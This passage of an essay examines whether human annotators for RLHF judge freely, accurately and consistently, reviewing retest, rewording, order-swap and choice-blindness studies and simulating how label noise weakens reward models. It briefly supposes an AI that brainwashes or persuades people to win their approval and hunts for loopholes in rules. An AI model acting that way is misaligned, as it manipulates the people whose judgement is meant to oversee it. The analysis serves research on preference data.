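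He then reviews proposed definitions. Max Harms suggested in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024) that an AI should avoid moving people's values away from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want, and Harms replied that he meant only a person's basic values. The AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes her plans, but it shouldn't tell her harrowing stories about pigs to make her care more about them. The same distinction separates the empty chocolate box from a change of heart. Byrnes partly withdrew the objection but sees no way to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he has in mind.

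Another proposal is that an AI should inform people without caring what they conclude. Byrnes thinks such an AI would be a hopeless teacher, because explaining something new requires wanting the listener to understand it. One reply is that the AI could aim for the listener to understand the evidence and arguments, and leave the conclusion to her. That seems a workable rule for someone explaining an answer to an annotator, but it doesn't specify which arguments to present, and a careful selection of true arguments can persuade the annotator of almost any conclusion.

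The objection does not apply equally to every account of agency. Frankfurt said his account was neutral on whether everything has a cause, and neither his account nor Christman's requires an uncaused self. One can also describe Bob's lie without mentioning free will: Bob has aims, he says something false, Ahmed believes it, and Ahmed's action then serves Bob's aims. But Byrnes does show that removing free will from the definition makes the hardest cases no easier, because teachers and propagandists both cause their listeners to want new things.

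Human annotation may not need a general definition of free judgment. Byrnes worries about an AI that searches for loopholes in the definition, and he declines to comment on language models. A company that wants its annotators to judge freely mostly needs to exclude known kinds of pressure, such as a bonus for approving the company's own product.

### Judging influence without values

Suppose an annotator asks whether a persuasive conversation has improved her judgement or corrupted it. The conversation may have changed the values she now uses to answer. She could use her earlier values instead, but then she has to ask whether the influences that produced them were legitimate, and so on back to childhood.

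Abram Demski's proposal can be read as a way of stopping this regress. Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, starts from a definition of trust. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about X if

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p

Alice defers to Bob about X if, on learning that Bob gives X probability p, she would give it probability p too. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that rational people should defer to their own future opinions in this way. But a person shouldn't defer to the opinion she will have in a year about what she ate for lunch yesterday, or to opinions she will form while drunk.

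An annotator can use this test before she starts. She might agree to defer to her judgment after an hour of checking references, but not after an hour with a chatbot that is trying to win her approval. Asking beforehand matters because, as Byrnes also points out, someone who has been brainwashed is happy about it afterwards.

Influences such as her upbringing still shape her advance judgement. Someone raised to distrust foreigners might refuse in advance to trust the person she would become after living abroad. A reader commenting on *Legitimate Deliberation* argues that ideas about legitimacy are preferences about how to settle conflicts among preferences. People hold several that conflict, and following different ones could lead to incompatible results. The commenter suggests that people can resolve these conflicts only by using the ideas of legitimacy they already have, one locally reasonable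 step at a time.

Demski expects legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. He lists dozens of signs of it, such as whether an argument has survived attempts to refute it and whether the person making it wanted a particular conclusion. He hopes that an AI with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would help people improve that idea, but he concedes that an idea of legitimacy that excluded many methods of manipulation and missed a few could easily lead to catastrophe.

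The regress is less damaging than it looks. People also need beliefs to decide what counts as evidence, but we don't conclude that a lie is as good as a correction. Elsa's cult fails by nearly everyone's standards, including those she held before she joined. The regress is a bigger problem in a case like Finley's, where people who disagree about compulsion and commerce will disagree about whether anything went wrong.

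### Whether free and informed people have coherent preferences

Neither the agency condition (that the evaluator is free) nor the truth condition (that the evaluator is well informed) is necessary for coherent preferences, and the two together are not sufficient. A developer therefore cannot test for all three properties just by looking for contradictions in the labels.

Lang and colleagues' formula shows that an evaluator's preferences can be coherent whatever her beliefs are and however she came by her values. It combines her beliefs and values into one number for each thing she sees, so if she always prefers the higher number, her preferences can't form a cycle. The evaluator who trusts a clean log is deceived, but she ranks a clean log above a visible error every time. Byrnes imagines an AI that brainwashes him into wanting as many paperclips as possible, after which he carries out a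 clever plan to make them. His preferences might be more coherent than before, since he would now care about only one thing.

Freedom and accurate beliefs are not enough because some choices have no best answer for the person making them. The would-be emigrant weighing poverty against political freedom may know everything relevant, be under no pressure, and still find neither country better. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives another kind of example. Even without deception or coercion, someone deciding whether to have a child can't find out beforehand what she will value as a parent, because having the child may change her values.

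Defining agency to require coherence would rescue the claim, but only by making it true by definition. Laura Ekstrom came close to this definition in *A Coherence Theory of Autonomy* (1993), where a preference is a person's own if it fits with the rest of what she accepts and prefers. Requiring coherence would make the emigrant unfree merely because her choice is hard, and a developer would learn nothing new about her labels from the definition. Kanwal and Tran treat coherence between layers, later endorsement and factual accuracy as separate limits, which is sensible because a system can respect any one of them while violating the others.

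### Surviving correction and having authority

The two conditions more plausibly matter for whether a preference would survive reflection and correction, because correction requires both an accurate belief and the ability to act on it. If an evaluator prefers a fasting plan only because she thinks it is safe for people with diabetes, she will stop preferring it when a doctor tells her otherwise. But if she can't revise her preferences, she may believe the doctor and still choose the plan, much as Frankfurt's addict keeps taking the drug.

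Even so, a preference can survive without having met either condition. A company might bribe an annotator to choose the answer she would have chosen anyway. Elsa may leave the cult, learn what it did to her, and find that she still loves jazz. But if the cult has trained its members never to question a belief, that belief will survive for as long as they obey. Survival is therefore good evidence for a preference only when the person could have given it up, which is the main reason agency matters here.

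A doctor whose parents pushed her into medicine can still judge whether a dose is safe. Whether a judgement should have authority over what a system does is a separate question, and the answer depends on why the developer asked for the judgement. If the developer wants evidence from annotators, manipulation matters only to the extent that it makes them wrong. Annotators need to be judging as free agents only if they sit on a representative panel whose verdict is supposed to bind the company.

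Panel members have a weaker duty to be right. Voters keep the right to vote even when they are mistaken, partly because anyone with the power to disqualify people for false beliefs could use it to control the result. Consent to surgery offers a more practical standard. Doctors must explain the operation and its risks, and nobody may force the patient to agree, but she can consent even if some of her beliefs about medicine are false. A panel could similarly require that members have the relevant facts and time to consider them, and that nobody deceives them.

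That standard may be too lenient in one respect. If a patient misunderstands her operation, the harm falls mostly on her, but a panel that misjudges fasting advice helps train a system that other people will use. The more a verdict affects people who had no part in it, the stronger the case for checking the facts behind it as well as whether the panel judged freely. The company has to make these checks while the panel is sitting, because misled or coached members can answer in as orderly and repeatable a way as members who thought for themselves.

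## Testing whether annotators are consistent

If an annotator's judgments change when nothing relevant has changed, that is evidence that she had no settled view, though consistent judgments don't prove that she was well informed or judging freely. Developers can look for such changes by showing her the same comparison again, rewording it, reversing the order of the two responses, or secretly swapping them after she has chosen. Several published tests change more than one thing at a time, so their headline figures are harder to interpret than they appear.

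### Asking again after three days

The simplest test is to ask the same person the same question again on a different date. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied chatbots that remember facts about their users. Its 87 participants supplied a profile of themselves and questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. A language model answered each question twice, once with access to the person's stored memories and once without. The participant then said which answer they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

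Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side 51 times (68.0%). When they had first called one answer much better, they repeated the choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it slightly better, they repeated it in 17 of 29 (58.6%).

These people were better placed to judge than most annotators because they were comparing answers to their own questions. The researchers also selected pairs of answers that differed substantially. Even so, people did not repeat about a third of their choices.

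Very different kinds of judgement could produce this figure. Suppose that on every pair a participant has a steady tendency to choose one answer 80% of the time. The chance that she makes the same choice twice is then

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Now suppose instead that she has a fixed preference on 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the other 64%. Her coin flips will match half the time, so the chance is

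0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

This is the disagreement between Zaller and Converse again. If she is flipping coins, nearly two thirds of her labels carry no information.

Asking each question four times would help separate the two explanations, but asking three times would not. Three answers to a two-way question either all match or split two to one, so how often all three match depends only on how often any two match. Both explanations predict that all three will match on 52% of pairs. With four answers, a participant with a steady 80/20 tendency would split evenly on about 15% of pairs, compared with 24% if she mixes fixed preferences with coin flips.

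The calculation assumes that participants always picked a side when they returned, but they could also answer "about the same", which would have counted as a mismatch. If eight of the 24 mismatches were ties, for example, participants reversed themselves only 16 times.

The sample is also small. The 75 judgements came from only ten people, so they are not fully independent. Even if they were, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 77%. The result for slight preferences, 17 matches out of 29, is compatible with guessing, since coin flips would do at least as well more than one time in five. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction.

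### Different scores for the same greeting

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in already published data. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, people scored answers on a scale of about 100 points, and sometimes the same person scored the same exchange more than once. The researchers found these cases using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar content are close together. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 is the maximum, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

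That rate is hard to interpret. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers to identical prompts. In the others the text differed at least slightly, so a person may reasonably like one answer more than the other. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 pairs gave a rate of 54.9%. The two rates evidently measure different things, so PRISM doesn't provide a single rate at which people contradict themselves.

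The best evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference to report | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
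| Constructed preference: a view assembled on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact: a problem with the task or the reading | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person | 63, 85 |

They recommend that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. Developers should treat constructed preferences with caution and improve how they ask the questions. Artefacts call for clearer tasks or better screening of annotators. Genuine preferences are suitable for training, including with methods that allow for disagreement between people.

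The classification explains what might have gone wrong in each case, but a developer can't use it to estimate how common each problem is across all the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the large disagreements only. That percentage would be the same however many other labels were consistent.

The researchers also assigned the categories by judgement, partly by asking whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought nobody could have one about a routine greeting or a thank-you, so they classified all 18 disagreements over generic exchanges as non-attitudes. They cite the strong link between type of content and category as support for the taxonomy, but much of that link comes from how they assigned the categories. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable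 constructed preference could produce the same scores.

The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may also have changed how she used the scale more than she changed her opinion. She might give a routine reply 50 because it is unremarkable, and later give it 100 because nothing is wrong with it. The 10 is harder to explain this way. Such shifts cancel out when developers compare answers scored in one sitting, so an annotator can look less stable when she repeats scores than when she repeats choices between two answers.

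### The same request in other words

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, to test whether wording affects ratings. No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings of similar prompts, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.70. This produced seven pairs of prompts and 673 cases in which one annotator had rated both prompts in a pair. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these cases (35.7%).

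Texts with similar embeddings can still mean different things. In one pair, both prompts concerned children tormenting a stray cat, but the second also asked for a description of the cat's injuries and decline over several days, so an annotator should rate it as worse. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in how harmful they were. According to their more detailed coding, annotators rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, in about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies. The 35.7% is therefore much too high as a measure of how often annotators contradicted themselves.

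Annotators did sometimes clearly reverse the expected order. On the four pairs where one prompt should have been worse, they rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of observations. One annotator gave the milder prompt about the cat 100 and the more graphic one 6.

The other three pairs made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. Annotators rated the two prompts within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these 281 cases, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave a rating of 100 to a prompt asking how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a prompt asking how to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

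Wording did not affect every pair in the same way. The first reactor prompt averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, so annotators tended to find the first wording more alarming. Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of annotators still rated them more than 30 points apart. Some rated the first prompt higher and others the second, so their differences cancelled out. Averaging over enough annotators would remove most of the variation in the security ratings but not the difference between the reactor prompts, which a reward model could learn as if it were a fact about harm.

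It might even reflect a real difference in harm. Someone who wants to ignore a reactor's alarms sounds like a saboteur, while someone who wants to maximise its power could be a reckless engineer. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that others might disagree and that independent checks would strengthen the result.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same wording twice, so we also don't know how much ratings would have changed without any rewording. In the PRISM cases, people sometimes changed a score by more than 30 points when the text was identical. The 16.7% combines this ordinary variation with the effect of wording, and separating them would require people to rate the original wording again.

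### Why stricter annotators may look more consistent

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators rate content as less harmful. When they split the PluriHarms annotators at the median for consistency, the less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. The correlation between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency is skewed towards permissive judgements rather than being random noise.

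Their measure of inconsistency doesn't involve asking anything twice, however. It takes an annotator's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as harm to children, and calculates

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected from a random sample of all her ratings

A value near 1 means an annotator's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of her ratings would. Most annotators averaged less than 1, which suggests they were responding to the content.

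However, prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Imagine five prompts about child safety that range from a worried parent's question to an openly criminal request. A strict annotator rates them 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100 (variance 6). Another annotator distinguishes between them and rates them 40, 40, 80, 90 and 100 (variance 640). If the expected variance is 1,000 for both, the strict annotator's inconsistency is 0.006 and the other's is 0.64.

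The second annotator now looks far more permissive and far less consistent, although she may have judged each prompt carefully and might give the same ratings tomorrow. The strict annotator's ratings are so close to the top of the scale that they can hardly vary. Dividing by the expected variance adjusts for how widely each person uses the scale overall, but it doesn't remove this ceiling effect within a theme.

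This may not explain the whole correlation. Retesting the same annotators on the same prompts would show whether the lenient ones contradict themselves more often. Until then, a developer who uses this measure to filter out "inconsistent" annotators may instead be removing those who make finer distinctions. Screening by background wouldn't help either, because demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted who scored high on the measure.

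### Reversing the order

An annotator can be consistent just because she always picks the option on the right. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. They attributed their choices to differences they thought they saw between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position.

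An order test repeats a comparison with the same prompt and answers but swaps the answers' positions on the screen. Suppose an annotator has a firm view on 60% of pairs and picks the right-hand answer on the rest. She will match all her earlier choices if the answers stay in their original positions, but only 60% of them if the positions are swapped. An annotator who instead flips a coin on the remaining 40% will match 80% of her earlier choices, on average, in either case.

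Many developers randomise which answer appears on which side. Over thousands of comparisons, this stops a habit of choosing the right-hand answer from favouring any one system, but each label the habit produces is still uninformative. Randomisation therefore turns the bias into noise, and a developer can only measure this noise by showing the same annotator some pairs again with the sides swapped.

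A judgement can pass an order test and still be invalid. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested a language model, GPT-5.2, in place of the human evaluators and showed it every pair of answers in both orders. The model chose the same answer both times on 77.7% of pairs, but even on those pairs it agreed with the user only 60.2% of the time. It also chose answers that used stored memories much more often than people did, and that preference didn't depend on the order of the answers.

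### Exchanging the answers after the choice

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test people's knowledge of their own choices. They showed participants photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, and asked them to explain the choice while looking at the photograph they had chosen. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and they gave confident, detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made. Later experiments on moral attitudes found higher detection rates, between 33% and 50%.

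Wu adapted the trick to RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published comparisons and picked the better answer in each. On half of the trials, a new page then showed the chosen answer by itself and asked the participant to justify the choice. In four trials per person, it showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

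In one pair, both answers addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the answer that explained the link between Lucifer and the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second answer for being specific and accurate.

Most justifications were less striking. In 42 of the 200 exchanges (21%), participants described something in the answer they had been shown. In 69 (34.5%), their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, and in 71 (35.5%), the reasons were too vague to connect to either, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting and people then checked it, so the lines between the categories are approximate.

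Participants had already made their choice before the exchange, so the 91% is not a rate of wrong labels. If a platform had saved that choice as usual, the label would have matched what the participant clicked. Wu argues that people who notice an exchange but don't object leave the same corrupted signal as people who don't notice. That is true only if something changed the label after the choice, and ordinary annotation has no hidden exchange.

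Labels sometimes change by accident. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people found only by checking the data by hand, months after the release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. The choice-blindness result suggests that asking annotators to confirm their recorded choices wouldn't reliably expose such errors.

Participants who didn't notice an exchange may still have had a preference. A participant may have had a good reason for choosing one paragraph and forgotten its exact wording a moment later, particularly because she could no longer see the alternative. The 69 justifications that fit the original choice suggest that participants often still had some of their original reasons in mind. Some people may also have noticed the exchange but assumed that they had misclicked. In total, 40% of participants showed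 some awareness of the exchanges, and nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never objected during the task.

The experiment is more informative about reasons than about preferences. Some developers check annotators' work by asking them to write down why they chose an answer. An auditor who read the Lucifer justification would find a specific, confident reason for an answer the participant had rejected. So a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a person made the choice for that reason, or made it at all.

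### Agreement between annotators

Most developers have no retest data, so they measure how often different annotators agree instead. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected unusually careful judgements for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts independently judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and the researchers encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each one. On average, two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time.

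Two people who flip coins will agree half the time, so researchers often report a statistic called kappa, which adjusts for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.428. It is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

Annotators agreed more on subjects where facts can settle more of the questions. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, compared with 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If chance agreement is 50%, annotators agreed about 75% of the time on law and 67% on the arts, a smaller gap than the labels "verifiable" and "subjective" might suggest.

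One likely reason is that Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors and kept only the two best for each question before showing them to the experts. They did this to make the comparisons difficult, but it also removed many cases that a fact would have settled. The experts' training also affects the figures. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of a practice set, and they had instructions on which quality to put first when several conflicted. Both measures encourage agreement without showing that the shared standard is the right one.

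Wu reports that the 50 participants in the choice-blindness experiment agreed with Anthropic's existing labels 56.1% of the time, below the roughly 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

Developers sometimes treat the rate of agreement as the highest accuracy a model of human preferences can reach. Lv and colleagues, for example, call their experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound. Whether it is one depends on why the experts disagree, because guessing and independent mistakes can produce the same rate, as they could for InstructGPT's annotators. If the experts all recognize the better report in 43% of pairs and guess at random on the rest, no model could match the majority verdict more than about 71% of the time. But if each expert independently identifies the better report 83% of the time, the majority of three will be right about 92% of the time, and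 a model that always picked the better report would match the majority that often.

If everyone answers independently each time, two people can't on average agree with each other more often than each agrees with herself. A developer who sees 71% agreement between experts needs to know how often each expert would make the same choice again. If that is also about 71%, their disagreements could come from inconsistency alone, without any difference in values. If it is 95%, most disagreements reflect lasting differences between people, and asking more experts would measure those differences but not resolve them.

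So the lower figure for the arts is ambiguous. One expert may consistently prefer bold interpretations and another cautious ones, or both may change their minds from day to day.

### Steady answers to different questions

Annotators can also disagree consistently because they interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, supportive or practical. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that she has just lost her job. One answer explains how unemployment benefits work, another sympathises with her, and a third lists what to do this week. Annotators with these three interpretations will each choose a different answer.

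None of these annotators will fail a consistency test, because waiting a week, rewording the user's message or reversing the order of the answers doesn't change how they read the word. If someone swapped the answers and an annotator noticed, that would only confirm that she remembered her choice.

From agreement statistics, a developer would learn that the three annotators differ, but could easily mistake this for a difference in values when they might all think that a person who has lost her job needs sympathy first and information later. The developer could test this by replacing "helpful" with a narrower question, such as "Which answer gives more useful information?" If the annotators then agree, their disagreement was at least partly about what "helpful" means. In *Safe RLHF*, narrower questions raised agreement by five to seven percentage points, which fits this explanation but doesn't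 prove it.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using differential item functioning, a statistical method from educational testing. Researchers compare people from different groups who give similar ratings overall and look for items that the groups rate differently. If annotators in two countries agree about most answers but disagree about polite refusals, they may understand politeness or refusal differently. The method can identify items to investigate, but it can't establish what the annotators had in mind when they rated them.

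Even these comparisons miss a mistake when everyone misunderstands the question in the same way. For example, everyone might take "harmless" to mean "inoffensive" and approve a polite answer that recommends a dangerous dose. Only someone who knows what the developer meant to measure could find the mistake.

### A small audit

A developer can combine most of these tests at modest cost. Suppose 50 annotators each make 400 comparisons. For each annotator, the developer picks 60 of her early comparisons at random and shows them to her again later:

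- 20 exactly as before;
- 20 with the user's request reworded but both answers unchanged;
- 20 with the answers in reverse order.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items before a repeat, and preferably waiting for another session, so that annotators are less likely to remember their choice. They also recommend checking that a new wording doesn't add or remove information. Having two people check this independently would be sensible, given the doubts about the reactor prompts.

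The exact repeats provide the baseline that the PluriHarms comparison lacked. If annotators match their earlier choices on 80% of exact repeats, 72% of reworded comparisons and 65% of reversed ones, then rewording accounts for about 8 percentage points of inconsistency and order for about 15. In this example, annotators also change 20% of their choices when nothing on the screen has changed.

To distinguish weak tendencies from random choices, the developer can show half of the exact repeats twice more, so that each annotator judges ten pairs four times. This brings the total to 80 extra comparisons per person, an increase of 20%. At 50 cents per comparison, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, these comparisons would add $2,000 to a $10,000 project. Their cheapest design uses only exact repeats and adds about 5% to the cost.

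The audit would give a much more precise estimate for the task as a whole than for any one annotator. Fifty people would make 1,000 comparisons of each kind, enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points. With only 20 comparisons, an annotator whose true rate is 70% could easily score anywhere between 50% and 90%. Ghafouri and colleagues think that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to measure individual consistency reliably, but that seems optimistic unless the aim is only to find people who answer almost at random.

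The developer should also offer a "no preference" option, to learn where preferences are weak. Lv and colleagues banned ties because people in their pilot studies used them mostly on borderline pairs, which then became the noisiest part of the data, but those are the pairs the developer needs to identify. When an annotator chooses "no preference", he can ask which answer she would pick if she had to. If she repeats these forced picks only half the time, they carry no signal and he can leave them out. If she repeats them 60% of the time, she has a slight tendency that may be worth keeping. He should pay the same for a "no preference" answer and still require the forced pick, so that annotators don't use the option to finish early.

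Different kinds of judgement should then produce different patterns:

| How the annotator judges | Exact repeat | Reworded | Reversed | "No preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a settled view of what the developer meant | High | High | High | Rare |
| Flips a coin | About half | About half | About half | Common, if she admits it |
| Takes the right-hand answer | High | High | Low | Common, if she admits it |
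| Reacts to particular words | High | Lower | High | Varies |
| Has a settled view of something else | High | High | High | Rare |

The audit leaves out secretly swapping annotators' choices, which requires deception and mainly tests whether they remember what they chose. Swaps could also contaminate later labels, since Wu cites evidence that people in the face experiments carried the swapped preferences into later choices.

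An annotator who consistently judges something other than helpfulness produces the same pattern of choices as one who understood the question. To tell them apart, the developer can ask a random half of the annotators a narrower question than "Which answer is more helpful?" and compare how often people in each half agree. He should also ask a few of them, before they choose, what they think a helpful answer would do for the person who lost her job.

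## What inconsistent labels do to a reward model

Random labelling mistakes, such as those of an annotator who clicks at random, reduce the differences between a reward model's scores, and a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. Mistakes that favour one kind of answer, such as always choosing the longer one, can change which answer scores higher. Collecting more labels with the same bias then only makes the developer more confident in the wrong result.

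### When errors cancel out

Suppose a share p of the labels on a pair would go to answer A if nobody made mistakes, and each label flips to the other answer with probability ε. Answer A keeps the labels that didn't flip and gains the ones that should have gone to B but did:

observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.75 and 20% of the labels flip, A receives 65% of the labels. A still leads, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. But the gap between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from about 1.10 to 0.62, and the developer needs nearly three times as many labels to distinguish A's lead from an even split.

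A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the calculation, since (0.65 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.75. Giving annotators the same comparison twice can help the developer estimate that rate, but only if the developer knows why annotators change their answers. The 68% match rate in the three-day retest could come from people with settled views who flip one label in five by accident. It could also come from people who really do prefer one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, in which case their labels would need no correction.

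Most pairs in a training set have only one label, so labeling errors have to cancel out across similar pairs. A reward model trained on a thousand comparisons between vague and precise explanations can learn that precise ones tend to win, even if 200 of the labels are wrong. This works only if the errors are unrelated to anything the model can detect in the text, such as length.

Now suppose 55% of labels would go to A on its merits, but a fifth of all labels go to B because it is longer. A then receives 0.8 × 55% = 44% of the labels, so B ranks above A. The table compares the two kinds of error, with the score gap in brackets.

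| A's share without errors | With 20% random flips | With a fifth of labels going to B for its length |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (0.20) | 53% (0.12) | 44% (−0.24) |
| 75% (1.10) | 65% (0.62) | 60% (0.41) |
| 95% (2.94) | 77% (1.21) | 76% (1.15) |

When the preference is strong, the two errors do almost the same damage. This bias reverses the order only on pairs where A's share would otherwise have been between 50% and 62.5%, so it does the most harm when the answers are nearly equal in merit.

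### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, on Anthropic's published comparisons. Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in the 160,800 training pairs, then tested the models on 8,552 other pairs. The reward margin is the average score difference between the preferred and rejected answers in the test pairs. It fell to half its original size at an estimated flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

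Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, hardly changed by comparison. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%, when the labels contained no information. Wu concludes that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss serious corruption.

Some of this result is reassuring, however. Random flips shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order, so the formula predicts a smaller margin with almost unchanged accuracy. It also predicts that the gap will halve at a flip rate of about 15% for pairs that split 95 to 5, and about 25% for pairs that split almost evenly. DeBERTa's result lies within that range, while Gemma's gap shrank less than the formula predicts. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more noise, but two models are too few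 to establish a trend.

Accuracy doesn't show all of the damage. With 10% of the training labels flipped, DeBERTa ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower, so it must have got about 6.1% of the pairs wrong that the other model got right, and about 5.2% right that the other got wrong. Some of these differences are not due to the flips, since two models trained on the original labels would also disagree about some pairs.

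The test labels contain mistakes too. Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of Anthropic's labels were already wrong, because the company's researchers agreed with its annotators only about 63% of the time. That estimate looks low, because if researchers and annotators made independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, a model whose true accuracy fell from 90% to 80% would have its measured accuracy fall only from 70% to 65%.

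Random flips make labels less informative about quality, and they can also strengthen a bias the labels already contain, such as a preference for longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and the model's score for it was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of them. At 50%, the scores were nearly equal, but longer answers still tended to score higher.

Wu then reversed either the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently after the small-margin reversal and 23% after the large-margin reversal.

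The result is surprising, since a reversed clear case contradicts the other labels more sharply than a reversed close call does. Wu attributes it to reward models learning disproportionately from close calls. But if a model scores A 1.1 points above B, a label preferring B changes the scores three times as much as a label preferring A, so reversed clear cases should also have a large effect. The experiment is also harsher than ordinary indecision, because Wu reversed every label in the group, while an annotator who can't choose between two similar answers will pick the worse one about half the time.

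Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether a weaker reward model leads to worse answers. In this method, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each model trained on flipped labels choose among up to 64 of them. The model trained on the original labels then scored the choices. The answers that model chose itself scored 0.335 higher than a random answer. For the models trained on flipped labels, this advantage shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%.

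The corrupted models' scores for the answers they chose rose with the number of answers available, even at 50% corruption. Any scoring rule would produce this pattern. If a computer gave 64 answers random scores, the highest would typically be more than two standard deviations above the average. Rising reward scores therefore aren't evidence that the answers are improving.

A model, not a person, judged the selected answers, and the labels it had learned from also contained errors. Wu also didn't train a language model on the corrupted rewards. The flips were simulated, so the experiments show what would happen at a given flip rate, but not how often annotators reverse their choices. The choice-blindness study doesn't give that rate either.

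### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer might drop the less consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated this with the harm ratings in PluriHarms. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, with 50 on the 100-point scale as the boundary between harmful and harmless. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

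In their more detailed account of the simulation, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when annotators were drawn only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Drawing from a random half would probably change some verdicts too, especially on prompts with ratings near 50. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the change is due to inconsistency.

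The average ratings from the two halves of the annotators differ by over 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also describe this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping the lower-rating half would raise the overall average by about half that.

It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better, because this measure of inconsistency has a ceiling effect. If the filter mostly leaves people who rate nearly everything as harmful, training on their labels would replace some random error with a bias towards strictness, and collecting more labels would not remove that bias.

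Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call it an open question whether filtering or weighting by their measures would improve one. To answer it, a developer would need to train reward models with and without the filter and compare them on prompts that experts had judged independently. The comparison should also include a model trained on a random half of the annotators, since dropping people reduces the amount of data.

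### People who disagree consistently

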